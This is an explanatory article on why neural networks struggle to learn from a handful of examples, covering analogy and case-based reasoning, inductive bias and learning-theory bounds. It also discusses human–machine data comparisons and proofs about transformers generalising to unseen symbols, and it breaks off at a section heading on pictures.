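# Learning from a handful of examples: why it is hard for neural networks, and whether analogy can help

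## What does learning from a handful of examples mean?

Few-shot learning means learning a new concept, rule or task from a handful of examples, typically one to ten. People do this routinely. Someone who has seen a single Segway can usually recognise another, even among similar-looking vehicles. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI, usually need far more examples. According to *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024), the best language models train on trillions of words, while children learn to talk from millions.

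One explanation for why neural networks struggle to learn from a handful of examples is that, unlike people, they do not compare the examples and extract the pattern they share. Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers propose building in this step through analogy or reasoning from stored cases. Both ideas use ordinary words in special senses, which need to be defined first.

### Networks, weights and generalisation

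A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence coded as numbers, into an output. It consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, puts the sum through a fixed function and sends the result on to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does, and nobody sets them by hand. They usually start as random numbers. During training, an algorithm runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. With θ for all the weights together, L(θ) for the loss and η for a small step size, one such move is

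θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows. Training repeats this over many examples, often many times over the same ones.

A network that gives the right answers on its training examples may only have memorised them. It generalises if it also gives the right answers on new inputs. This is easier when the new inputs resemble the training examples, and much harder when they are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data, for instance because they use symbols that never occurred in training.

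### A rule about syllables

*Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, 1999) describes a small experiment of this kind, in which babies heard about two minutes of synthetic speech. One group heard sixteen three-syllable "sentences" such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", three times each. These follow the rule ABA, in which the last syllable repeats the first. Another group heard sentences such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na", which follow the rule ABB. Then both groups heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" (ABA) and "wo fe fe" (ABB). Fifteen of the sixteen infants attended longer to the sentences that broke their group's rule, and the average was 9.0 seconds for those sentences and 6.3 seconds for the ones that followed it. Because every test syllable was new, the babies could not have told the sentences apart by tracking which syllables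 tend to follow which. A further experiment compared AAB with ABB, so that noticing a doubled syllable would not help either, and all sixteen infants attended longer to the sentences that broke their group's rule.

Later studies make it doubtful that babies pick up the rule from two minutes of speech. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the study closely in four laboratories with 96 infants and did not reproduce the result. *ManyBabies 3*, a looser replication by Visser and colleagues, tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect. *Brief Report*, a follow-up on 86 of those infants, also found no evidence of rule learning. The rule is still a good example, because an adult who reads "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe …" can easily finish the line, even when the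 syllables are new to them.

Surface similarity is likeness in the features of the items themselves, such as shape, colour, wording or, in this example, syllables. "Wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" are very similar on the surface, since they differ in only one syllable out of three. Relational structure is how the parts of an example stand to one another, whatever the parts are. "Wo fe wo" and "ga ti ga" have no syllable in common but exactly the same relational structure. In logical notation, this is the contrast between an attribute, which is a statement about one thing, such as IS-WO(first syllable), and a relation, which is a statement about two or more, such as SAME(first syllable, third syllable). The rule ABA consists only of relations: SAME(first, third) and not SAME(first, second).

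An exemplar is a single example, such as "ga ti ga", that a learner stores or is shown in its original form. A schema is the abstract pattern that several exemplars share once their particular content is removed, in this case "X Y X". A learner that has only the sixteen ABA exemplars and can compare sentences only by their syllables would have to guess between "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", because the two are equally unlike everything in its memory.

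Analogy matches two situations by the relations they share and uses what is known about the first to fill a gap in the second. For example, to complete "wo fe" by analogy with "ga ti ga", one pairs "ga" with "wo" and "ti" with "fe". Since "ga" repeats at the end of the first sequence, "wo" should repeat at the end of the second. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving a similar solved one, adapting its solution and storing the result for later use. Rissland (2006) gives the example of lawyers in the Anglo-American tradition, who argue from precedent in much the same way.

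### Three situations that all count as "few-shot"

Suppose someone wants a network to learn the ABA rule from a few sentences. There are three quite different ways to go about it.

One is to train a network from scratch. Its weights start out random and it gets no other data, so it has to learn everything about syllables and repetition from the few sentences. Marcus and colleagues simulated this with a simple recurrent network, a small network that processes a sequence one word at a time. It could not tell the consistent test sentences from the inconsistent ones. They argued that training changes the connection weights for each word separately, so nothing the network learns about "ga" and "ti" carries over to "wo" and "fe".

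Another way is fine-tuning, which takes a pretrained model, already trained on a very large body of general data, and continues training it on the few sentences. The update rule is the same as before, but the starting weights are no longer random. Test-time training is a special case of fine-tuning that updates the model's weights on the few examples of the problem the model has to solve.

The last way leaves the weights alone. The user writes "ga ti ga, li na li, ni la ni, wo fe" into the prompt of a large language model and lets the model continue the text. This is in-context learning. In symbols, the model computes the probability

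p_θ(answer | examples, question)

with θ fixed, so the examples are part of the input and training plays no part. It may seem odd to call this learning at all. Irie and Lake treat it as a close relative of metalearning, in which a network trains on a long series of small learning problems, each with its own demonstrations, question and correct answer. Training adjusts θ to make the probability above as high as possible across all of them, so the network in effect practises learning from a few examples. They think that predicting varied text gives language models some of the same practice.

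In all three cases, "few" counts only the examples of the new task. A pretrained model that needs three sentences in its prompt may have already trained on trillions of words, while a network trained from scratch on the same three sentences has no other training data. The claim that "neural networks cannot learn from a few examples" can therefore be false of the first and true of the second, and some of the disagreement in the literature comes from this difference.

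### The argument

The explanation and its remedy can be set out as four premises:

1. Learning from a few examples requires extracting a schema from them.
2. Neural networks have no step that does this.
3. They therefore need many examples.
4. Analogical or case-based mechanisms would supply the missing step.

Few people have defended all four in exactly this form. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) come closest in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, where they argue against the view that neural networks are adequate models of the human mind. They report that an earlier analogy-based program learned a pattern of this sort from sixteen sentences, as many as the infants had heard, while network models needed orders of magnitude more. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go player, trained on over 30 million games, which would take a person playing twelve games a day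 almost 7,000 years. The failed replications weaken the comparison with infants, but the contrast between the two kinds of program does not depend on it.

Forbus and colleagues also offer a diagnosis, a specific version of premise 2. A network stores what it learns in vectors, which are long lists of numbers. They argue that this format has "pureed" the relations, so the network needs a great deal of data to recover structure that was there to begin with. Their most direct evidence comes from the task of judging whether a statement such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA" is likely to be true. A system by Liang and Forbus that kept the statements in relational form achieved the best performance at the time, with orders of magnitude fewer examples than its vector-based rivals. They only "suspect" that the relational format explains why it needed fewer examples.

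The remedy from Forbus and colleagues combines a program that matches two descriptions by their relations, a program that retrieves similar cases from memory and a program that merges close examples into a generalisation. In tests on physics exam problems, the system needed only one or two earlier examples to learn something it could transfer. The retrieval part belongs to the older tradition of case-based reasoning, which *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) traces to Roger Schank's work of 1982. It points out that such models learn, if at all, by adding or changing remembered episodes, while their ability to make analogies stays as the programmers built it. Forbus and colleagues concede that neural networks' need for so much data "does not necessarily matter" in practical applications, but they argue that it makes networks a poor account of people.

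In her review *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) argues that it makes little sense to train a system on tens of thousands of examples if the goal is humanlike abstraction, because "the essence of abstraction and analogy is few-shot learning". Her main example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which one picks the figure that completes a pattern. The standard test has 60 problems, far too few to train a deep network, so researchers generated more than a million similar ones. People take the test without such practice, though Mitchell suggests that their "training" is the development of core concepts, much of it in early childhood.

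Mitchell agrees with Forbus and colleagues that analogy matters, but disagrees about how to build it. Programs that map one structure onto another need someone to divide each situation into objects, attributes and relations beforehand, and she thinks much of the work of analogy is in making that division. She considers other approaches potentially more promising, including metalearning, a way of training networks. So her review supports the claims about few-shot learning and data, but gives much weaker support to premise 4 in the form that Forbus and colleagues defend.

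The psychologist Keith Holyoak and his colleagues have taken different positions on different kinds of network. In *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy* (Ichien, Liu and colleagues, 2023), they criticise networks that train directly on one type of analogy problem, because these need huge sets of near-identical problems, whereas a person gets only general instructions. They propose letting a network learn to recognise objects and their parts, and then applying a general comparison procedure that needs no training on analogies. In *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (Lee, Webb and colleagues, 2025), they grant that the gap between people and deep learning on few-shot tasks has narrowed dramatically for categories that depend on simple visual features. They find it still large for categories that depend on relations between objects,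 such as whether one shape lies inside another. Their own model follows premise 4 almost literally. It describes each picture as a graph of objects and relations, aligns the graphs of a few examples and averages them into a schema. It beat a version that averaged one feature vector per picture, though in the main test the graphs came straight from the program that drew the pictures, so the model did not have to find the objects or relations itself.

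The same group has moved far from premise 2 in its work on large language models. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu describe a consensus among cognitive scientists that analogy depends on comparing explicit representations of relations. They report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, solved a broad range of analogy problems without being trained on them, though it failed on a problem that required building and using simple tools. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they suggested that in-context learning may depend on analogy, or more generally on schema induction, the extraction of a schema from examples. If so, these models have the step that they lack according to premise 2, and they acquired it through training.

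*Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, an earlier DeepMind paper by Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019), challenges premise 2. After training ordinary networks on 600,000 visual analogy questions, they concluded that networks are "not fundamentally limited" in generalising beyond their training data. They found that the choice of training data and the way the network received it mattered most, and that an elaborate architecture was not needed. Because they used so many questions, their objection does not challenge the claim that networks need a lot of data.

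Irie and Lake dispute the inference in premise 3. They accept that networks have usually needed a lot of data, but they attribute this to ordinary training, which gives a network no incentive to learn as much as possible from a few examples and no chance to practise doing so. On this account, a network could have every mechanism it needs but lack practice, and different training would solve the problem, with or without analogy.

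## Why can a few examples not settle a rule, and how do people manage?

The sixteen ABA sentences from the infant experiment fit the rule "the last syllable repeats the first". They also fit "the last syllable repeats the first, and both are ga, li, ni or ta", because every sentence began with one of those four syllables, and they fit "these sixteen sentences and no others". Only the first rule allows "wo fe wo", which the infants had not heard. Studying the sixteen sentences for longer will not show which rule is right, so a baby, adult or neural network that picks the first rule must already have had some reason to prefer it.

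### Counting the rules that fit

With syllables it is hard to say how many alternative rules there are, but with bits one can count them. Take inputs of four bits, such as 1010, and rules that give each input a yes or a no. There are 2⁴ = 16 inputs and two possible answers for each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. Suppose a learner sees five of the inputs with their answers:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
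| 0000 | yes |
| 1000 | no |
| 0100 | yes |
| 0010 | no |
| 0001 | yes |

Each example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so after five examples, 65,536 / 2⁵ = 2,048 rules still fit. For the unseen input 1010, 1,024 of these rules give yes and 1,024 give no, because each rule that gives yes can be paired with one that gives no there and is otherwise identical. The same even split holds for all eleven unseen inputs. A learner that treats all the rules alike has therefore learned nothing about those inputs from the five examples.

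Now suppose the learner considers only the affine functions. These take the exclusive-or of some of the bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and may then negate the result. Every affine function of four bits has the form

f(x) = c₀ ⊕ c₁x₁ ⊕ c₂x₂ ⊕ c₃x₃ ⊕ c₄x₄

where ⊕ is exclusive-or and each c is 0 or 1. That makes 2⁵ = 32 functions, and the five examples leave exactly one of them. The answer for 0000 gives c₀ = 1. Each of the other inputs contains a single 1, so comparing its answer with the answer for 0000 shows whether that bit matters. The first and third bits do and the others do not, so f(x) = 1 ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₃, which gives yes exactly when the first and third bits are the same. This is the ABA relation again, in bits, and the answer for 1010 is yes.

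The examples have to be well chosen. The answer for 1100 follows from the answers for 0000, 1000 and 0100, so it would have added no information. Five different inputs picked at random determine the affine function 8 times out of 13.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some rules to others that fit its examples equally well. One such bias is to consider only affine functions, which is also the restriction under which analogical proportions (inferences from "a is to b as c is to d") never go wrong. Another is to give each new input the answer of the most similar example. Here that bias gives the wrong answer for 1010, because the closest examples, 1000 and 0010, each differ from it in one bit and both have the answer no.

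The affine bias lets a learner generalise from five examples, but it can also mislead it. If the true rule is "at least three of the bits are 1", the answer to all five examples is no, and the affine learner concludes that the answer is always no. It is then wrong on five of the eleven inputs it has not seen.

### How many examples are enough

Learning theory has a standard bound on the number of examples a learner needs. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad rule fits one randomly drawn example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent ones with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the learner has |H| rules to choose from, the probability that any bad rule fits all m examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). To push this below a small number δ, it is enough that

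m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that any rule in H that fits them all will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The bound assumes that the true rule is in H and that the test inputs come from the same source as the examples.

With ten-bit inputs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner that allows only the 2¹¹ = 2,048 affine functions needs at most (7.62 + 3.00) / 0.1, or about 107 examples. For a learner that allows all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, the bound is about 7,130 examples, although only 1,024 different inputs exist. Both bounds are higher than necessary. Eleven well-chosen examples are enough to identify an affine function of ten bits, and about 13 random ones are enough on average. A learner that allows every function can only guess on inputs it has not seen, so to be right on 90 per cent of inputs it must have seen about 80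 per cent of them, or some 820. Nearly all of the difference between the two learners comes from their bias, meaning which functions they allow.

A bias can favour some rules without excluding the others. The same bound holds with ln(1/P) in place of ln|H|, where P is the weight the learner gives the true rule before it sees any examples, provided it always picks the rule with the greatest weight among the rules that fit the examples. Suppose the learner spreads half of its weight evenly over the affine functions and the other half over everything else. If the true rule is affine, the learner needs 114 examples, compared with 107 if it considered only affine functions. A large neural network can represent almost any function of its inputs, so the number of examples it needs depends on which functions its training favours.

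### What people bring with them

People learn rules from a few examples, so they must have strong biases, which raises the question of where those biases come from. If young babies preferred rules about repetition, that would suggest that the bias is inborn or forms very early. The 1999 infant experiment seemed to support this. In its second version, the researchers chose the syllables so that features such as voicing could not reveal the pattern, and 15 of 16 infants still attended longer to the sentences that broke the rule (7.35 seconds, against 5.6 for those that followed it).

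The replications undercut this. *ManyBabies 3* found no effect of the infants' age, multilingual upbringing or testing method, and 30 of its 31 samples showed no evidence of rule learning. A null result with babies is hard to interpret, though, because they may notice the pattern without their looking times showing it. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a decade of such joint projects and concluded that infant research methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot fix. Still, the infant data cannot currently support the claim that people start out with a bias towards relational rules.

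The best-known evidence from adults concerns handwriting. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, showed people one character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another drawing of it among twenty characters from the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5 per cent of the time. A standard deep network trained on thirty other alphabets was wrong 13.5 per cent of the time, and the researchers' own program 3.3 per cent. The program described each character as a series of pen strokes, and it had learned from the same thirty alphabets what strokes usually look like and how they join. Its bias was to treat two drawings as the same character if similar pen movements would produce both.

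In a 2019 progress report, the same researchers found that a network trained by metalearning still got about 14 per cent of answers wrong on this test. Adding more alphabets and rotated copies of the characters cut the error rate to 6 per cent. The researchers saw much less progress on other things people can do after seeing a single character, such as inventing new characters in the same style.

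Adults who take the handwriting test have been reading and writing for most of their lives. Nam and McClelland raised this problem in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* (2021) and tried to find a task with which people would have less experience. They used a simplified Sudoku puzzle, in which the solver works out the only digit that can go in a marked cell, and screened out people who already knew Sudoku. The 271 participants worked through one example, with no mention of a general rule, and then 25 practice puzzles with explanations of their mistakes. In the practice puzzles, the marked cell was always in the same place, and the digits that mattered always came from the same set of four. Both varied in the 64 test puzzles that followed.

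Only 88 participants, about a third, learned to solve the puzzles reliably during practice. Nam and McClelland estimate that almost a third of these had a working method from the first practice puzzle and 93 per cent by the tenth. New digits made no difference to them. When the puzzle switched from rows to columns, their accuracy was still 85 per cent at the start, though they took about a quarter longer. Raters judged 79 per cent of this group's explanations of their method valid, against 12 per cent for people who had been guessing between the two most likely digits.

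Schooling, or something that goes with it, mattered. The 88 included none of the 40 participants who had taken neither algebra nor geometry in high school. This is a correlation, and years of education alone explained only 3 per cent of the variation in scores. But the pattern fits Nam and McClelland's proposal that people gradually learn how to learn, and that instructions and explanations help them build explicit rules.

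The same study clearly demonstrates inductive bias in a network. Nam and McClelland trained a network designed for Sudoku on the restricted practice puzzles. The network used the same weights for every cell, so it treated all positions alike. It needed many passes through 300 different puzzles to do about as well as the successful participants. It then solved puzzles with new positions almost perfectly but failed every puzzle with new digits. When they changed the design so that the network also treated all nine digits alike, it needed only 25 puzzles, the same number that people had practised on, and it could solve puzzles with new digits. It still had to go over those 25 puzzles 40,000 times in total.

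People can often recognise a rule from one example without training, but not especially reliably. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, gave 25 people a simplified version of Raven's matrices. Each puzzle showed one row of figures that followed a rule, such as "the shape stays constant", and asked which of two other rows followed the same rule. People with no training on the puzzles got 27 per cent wrong, where guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. The best of four kinds of network also got 27 per cent wrong, after training on hundreds of thousands of rows that followed other rules, and it tended to do badly on the same rules as people did. People also get a fair share of the letter-string puzzles that researchers use to test language models wrong.

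People are even less reliable when the two situations look nothing alike. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue around it, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only about one person in ten thinks of it. Before the puzzle, some participants read a story about a general who has to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will go off if the whole army passes, so the general sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. About three in ten of these participants came up with the rays solution. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three quarters did. So most of them could use the analogy, but fewer than half of those noticed it without the hint.

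In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) then tested what would help people notice the analogy. With only one story, summarising it or being given the principle in words or as a diagram helped little. With two stories from different settings, many people worked out a schema simply by describing how the stories were alike. The better their schema, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem. Stating the principle also helped when people had two stories.

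These experiments are the best support for the premise that learning from a few examples requires extracting a schema, since comparing examples helped and the quality of the schema predicted success. They also show that people often do not extract a schema unless something prompts them to compare, so a network's failure to see that two examples share a relation does not by itself make it different from people.

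### Comparing people's data with machines' data

People therefore rely on biases that they get partly from experience, and networks get theirs partly from training data. Whether networks need more examples than people depends on how one counts that earlier experience. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that the gap is enormous. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Patel puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. Those figures give a ratio of roughly 50,000 to a million, which is still vast.

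Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, had argued the opposite shortly before, because most such comparisons set experienced people against inexperienced networks. One of Knoche's examples is a 2018 study in which Dubey and colleagues removed the cues that people rely on from a simple video game, for instance by disguising ladders and making monsters look like plain blocks. With the main visual cues gone, players needed over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under two. An AI agent that had learned the game from scratch was mostly unaffected, because it had never used those cues. People's speed in the original game evidently came from what they already knew about ladders and monsters.

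Knoche also cites EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to play from scratch. After the equivalent of two hours' play, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. On nine of the others, many of which reward long exploration, people still beat every program in the comparison. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, objects in the comments that the two-hour figure leaves out the practice such systems get by replaying old games and playing imagined ones. He thinks this practice should count when comparing them with people.

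**Evolution.** Patel doubts that a newborn's brain already contains the equivalent of pretraining, because the genome is too small. Patel estimates that it holds 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely settled how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The genome's small size is a good argument against inherited knowledge but a weak one against an inherited bias, which can be very compact. For example, the four-word instruction "consider only affine functions" cuts the number of possible rules for ten bits from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2,048.

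Children also see, hear and touch, and Knoche thinks this changes how they compare with language models. Knoche uses measurements of how much information the retina passes on to estimate that a twelve-year-old's eyes have delivered about fifteen times as much information as the text used to train a leading open model. Patel puts all sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would make it a small fraction of that text. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least several thousand, and there is no agreed way to convert visual input into tokens.

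Patel and Byrnes have a better argument that does not depend on the conversion. People born blind, or deaf and blind, receive far less sensory data but are just as intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. The quantity of sensory data is therefore unlikely to explain how people learn so quickly, though prior knowledge could still explain it, as Knoche more broadly claims.

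**Size.** The human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, and Knoche points out that this is perhaps fifteen times the number of weights in the largest models. Bigger models need less data to do equally well, so size might account for some of the gap. Patel replies with the formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to the loss of language models in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however large N and D are, and the other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When developers split their computing budget optimally between N and D, the weights term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. If N becomes infinite, the weights term vanishes and the data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. D can therefore shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5,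 which is close to Patel's figure of roughly 10. An infinitely large model of this kind would still need thousands of times more text than a person.

Readers who replied to Patel found a gap in this argument. The formula describes how well a model predicts the next word, a task people would do very badly at. One reader suggested that learning an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt would be a fairer test, and thought language models might do better than people at it. Another pointed out that a small drop in loss might make a model much quicker to learn new tasks. Neither offered measurements, but they are right that the formula does not predict how many examples a trained model needs to learn something new.

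This objection does not affect another of Patel's arguments. Even after pretraining, AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Knoche observes that a language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt. The two observations are compatible because Patel is describing training that changes the weights, while Knoche is describing in-context learning. A few examples are enough when the model's existing representations cover the new task; otherwise, companies collect thousands.

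Byrnes proposes a test of the remaining disagreement that would be fair to both sides. A general learning program would spend the equivalent of eighteen years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then get thirty hours of driving practice. Byrnes says that no existing program would then be able to drive as a person can, and that Waymo and Tesla would have taken this route if one could. Knoche agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives 60 per cent odds that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving, which is much more than thirty hours. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in a reply to Patel, thinks that the field should build on what current models do well and worry less about how they fall short of people. His view concerns research priorities and doesn't address the size of the gap.

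A more modest comparison is to teach people and networks the same new thing. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and 530 people on sequences that followed a rule. They varied how diverse and how repetitive the practice examples were, then tested whether each learner could apply the rule to new cases or only remember old ones. People and transformers responded to these changes in very similar ways. This suggests that, for both, the choice of practice examples can determine whether a learner picks up the rule at all. It does not show that the two need equally many examples, because the people brought a lifetime of experience to the task.

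## Why does training a network so often miss the relation between examples?

Training adjusts a network only to lower its loss, and every rule that fits the training examples lowers the loss equally well. A rule that fits them without using the relation, such as a list of the sixteen ABA sentences, is called a shortcut, and it fails when the syllables change.

Premise 2, that neural networks have no step for extracting a schema, would explain why they take shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that they can compare the parts of an example, but training does too little to make them do so. Proofs and experiments on networks trained from scratch help decide between the two explanations.

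### Training on some letters and testing on others

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, define the kind of rule at issue. A template is a string with wildcards in it, such as αα or αβα. To make an example, one picks a template and replaces each wildcard with a letter, using different letters for different wildcards. Every template has a label, and the network has to learn to give the right label for each string. The simplest such template task has the templates αα, labelled +1 for "same", and αβ, labelled −1 for "different". The training data might be:

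| Example | Label |
|---|---|
| AA | +1 |
| BB | +1 |
| AB | −1 |
| BA | −1 |

The test uses letters that never occur in training. The right answers are +1 for CC and −1 for CD. Telling ABA sentences from ABB ones is also a template task, with the templates αβα and αββ. Predicting what a short program prints when only its variable names change is another.

### Why a fully connected network fails

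In a fully connected network, every unit receives every number from the layer before it, and each connection has its own weight. Suppose each letter at each position has its own input, so that 26 letters and two positions give 52 inputs. The string AB sets "A in first place" and "B in second place" to 1 and the other 50 to 0. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that training such a network cannot teach it to tell "same" from "different" for new letters, however much data it gets.

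1. C and D never occur in training, so the inputs "C in second place" and "D in second place" are 0 in every training example.
2. Exchange these two inputs and leave the first-place inputs alone. Every training example stays exactly as it was.
3. Before training, the weights on the two inputs are random numbers from the same distribution. A starting network with these weights exchanged is therefore exactly as likely as the original.
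4. The training data are the same for both starting networks, so training changes both in the same way. After any number of steps, the trained network and its twin with the exchanged weights are still equally likely.
5. The original network's output for CD is the same as its twin's output for CC. Across all random starts, the outputs for CC and CD therefore have the same distribution.

The average output is then the same number a for both strings, although the right answers are +1 for CC and −1 for CD. The expected squared error is at least (a − 1)² for CC and at least (a + 1)² for CD, so it is at least 1 for one of the strings. A network that always answered 0 would have a squared error of exactly 1 on both. A particular network may still get both strings right, but only because its random starting weights happened to suit them.

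The proof covers the usual training methods and any set of templates made up entirely of wildcards, as long as the templates don't all have the same label. A large enough network can represent the right rule with some setting of its weights, so the proof is about what training finds. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues made a similar argument about their simple recurrent network.

The proof works only if each letter has a separate input at each position. Many networks instead look up one list of numbers for each letter, called its embedding, and use it wherever the letter occurs. Exchanging C and D then changes both positions, turning CC into DD and CD into DC. The proof would show only that the network treats CC like DD, which is correct.

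### What a transformer does differently

Transformers have an operation called attention, which compares the symbols at different positions and uses the results to set how much information each position takes from the others. In its simplest form, the comparison gives 1 if two positions hold the same letter and 0 if they do not. For CC, all four entries in the two-by-two table of comparisons are 1. For CD, the entries on the diagonal are 1 and the other two are 0. AA gives the same table as CC, and AB gives the same table as CD, so a network that uses the table can treat CC like AA even though the two strings have no letter in common.

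Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that this is enough for template tasks in which the label is a number and no string fits two templates. For any string x that fits a template z, the error of the trained network satisfies

|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here f̂(x) is the network's answer, f*(z) is the right one, n is the number of training examples, and C and c are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings.

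The quantity ρ measures data diversity. It is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one letter replaces a wildcard in an example of any one template. If all 26 letters are equally likely, each appears in 2 out of 26 "different" pairs, so ρ is 13.

Adding examples shrinks the first term, but the second shrinks only if the examples are more varied. With 26 letters, √(1/ρ) stays at 0.28 however many examples there are, while with 10,000 letters it is 0.014. Because C is unknown, these numbers are not error rates, but they show how much variety matters. The sixteen ABA sentences all began with one of four syllables, so some syllable appeared in at least a quarter of them. That means ρ was at most 4, and the theorem guarantees very little for data like that.

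The theorem describes a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the last layer trains, and it gives an upper limit on the error, so real networks may do better. In the researchers' experiments, small transformers needed fewer examples when all their weights trained, but still a very large number for such simple tasks. The alphabet in these experiments had as many letters as there were examples, so the variety of letters grew with the number of examples.

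The proof also suggested a way to reduce the data needed. A transformer has to learn how to compare symbols, and equality is only one of many comparisons it could learn. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added one trainable number to each attention head (one of several units that compute attention in parallel), which lets training strengthen the equality comparison directly. On several template tasks, this cut the number of examples needed to about a tenth. A very small bias towards relations can therefore greatly reduce how much data a network needs, as we would expect from premise 4, although the change does not involve analogy between stored cases.

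### Copying a symbol that never appeared

Anyone completing "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe" has to produce the syllable "wo", which is harder for a network than giving a label. Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which a network trains on copying the symbols A, B and C and then has to copy D. They proved that when the embeddings are very long, the early stage of training does nothing to reduce the error on D. The network learns to pass on the embeddings of A, B and C. Embeddings are lists of numbers, and random lists that long are almost perpendicular to one another, so what the network learns about the first three symbols hardly affects the fourth.

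Adding a second trainable number to each head removes the obstacle by letting the head pass on any embedding unchanged. The researchers also added both numbers to every head of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, increasing its 117 million weights by 288. When trained from scratch, the modified model was slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text.

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found that a similar fix fails when a problem contains several new symbols. Their networks had to solve logic problems such as "If A then B. Facts: A. Query: B?" and write out the reasoning. A hundred symbols appeared only in the test. With an added copying mechanism and a large training vocabulary, the network handled problems in which only the query symbol was new. It failed when every symbol was new, however varied the training data.

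The cause lies in how the network chooses its output. It scores each symbol by multiplying its own internal state by that symbol's list of numbers. For two symbols i and j that are never the right answer in training, Lazić and colleagues showed that one training step changes the distance between their lists as follows:

new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay (a routine part of training that shrinks all weights a little), r is the maximum size of the internal state, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either symbol. As the network learns never to produce the two symbols, p falls towards zero. Once r²p is smaller than λ, every step moves the two lists closer together. In many models the same lists also serve as the input embeddings, so these models eventually can't tell one new symbol from another.

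Keeping the lists at their random starting values during training prevented the collapse, and all the networks then generalised to new symbols. The copying mechanism improved their accuracy or reduced the variety of data they needed. Resetting the lists every hundred steps also worked if the data were varied enough or the network had the copying mechanism. Lazić and colleagues call both remedies somewhat unsatisfactory for general-purpose models, which usually benefit from learning the lists.

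The collapse also occurs in models that people use, such as Google's Gemma 3. These models have 99 tokens that the developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, the average similarity between the embeddings of these tokens is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, on a scale where 1 means that they point the same way. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. In the largest model, the similarity between unused tokens was lower, at 0.24.

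### Same or different in pictures

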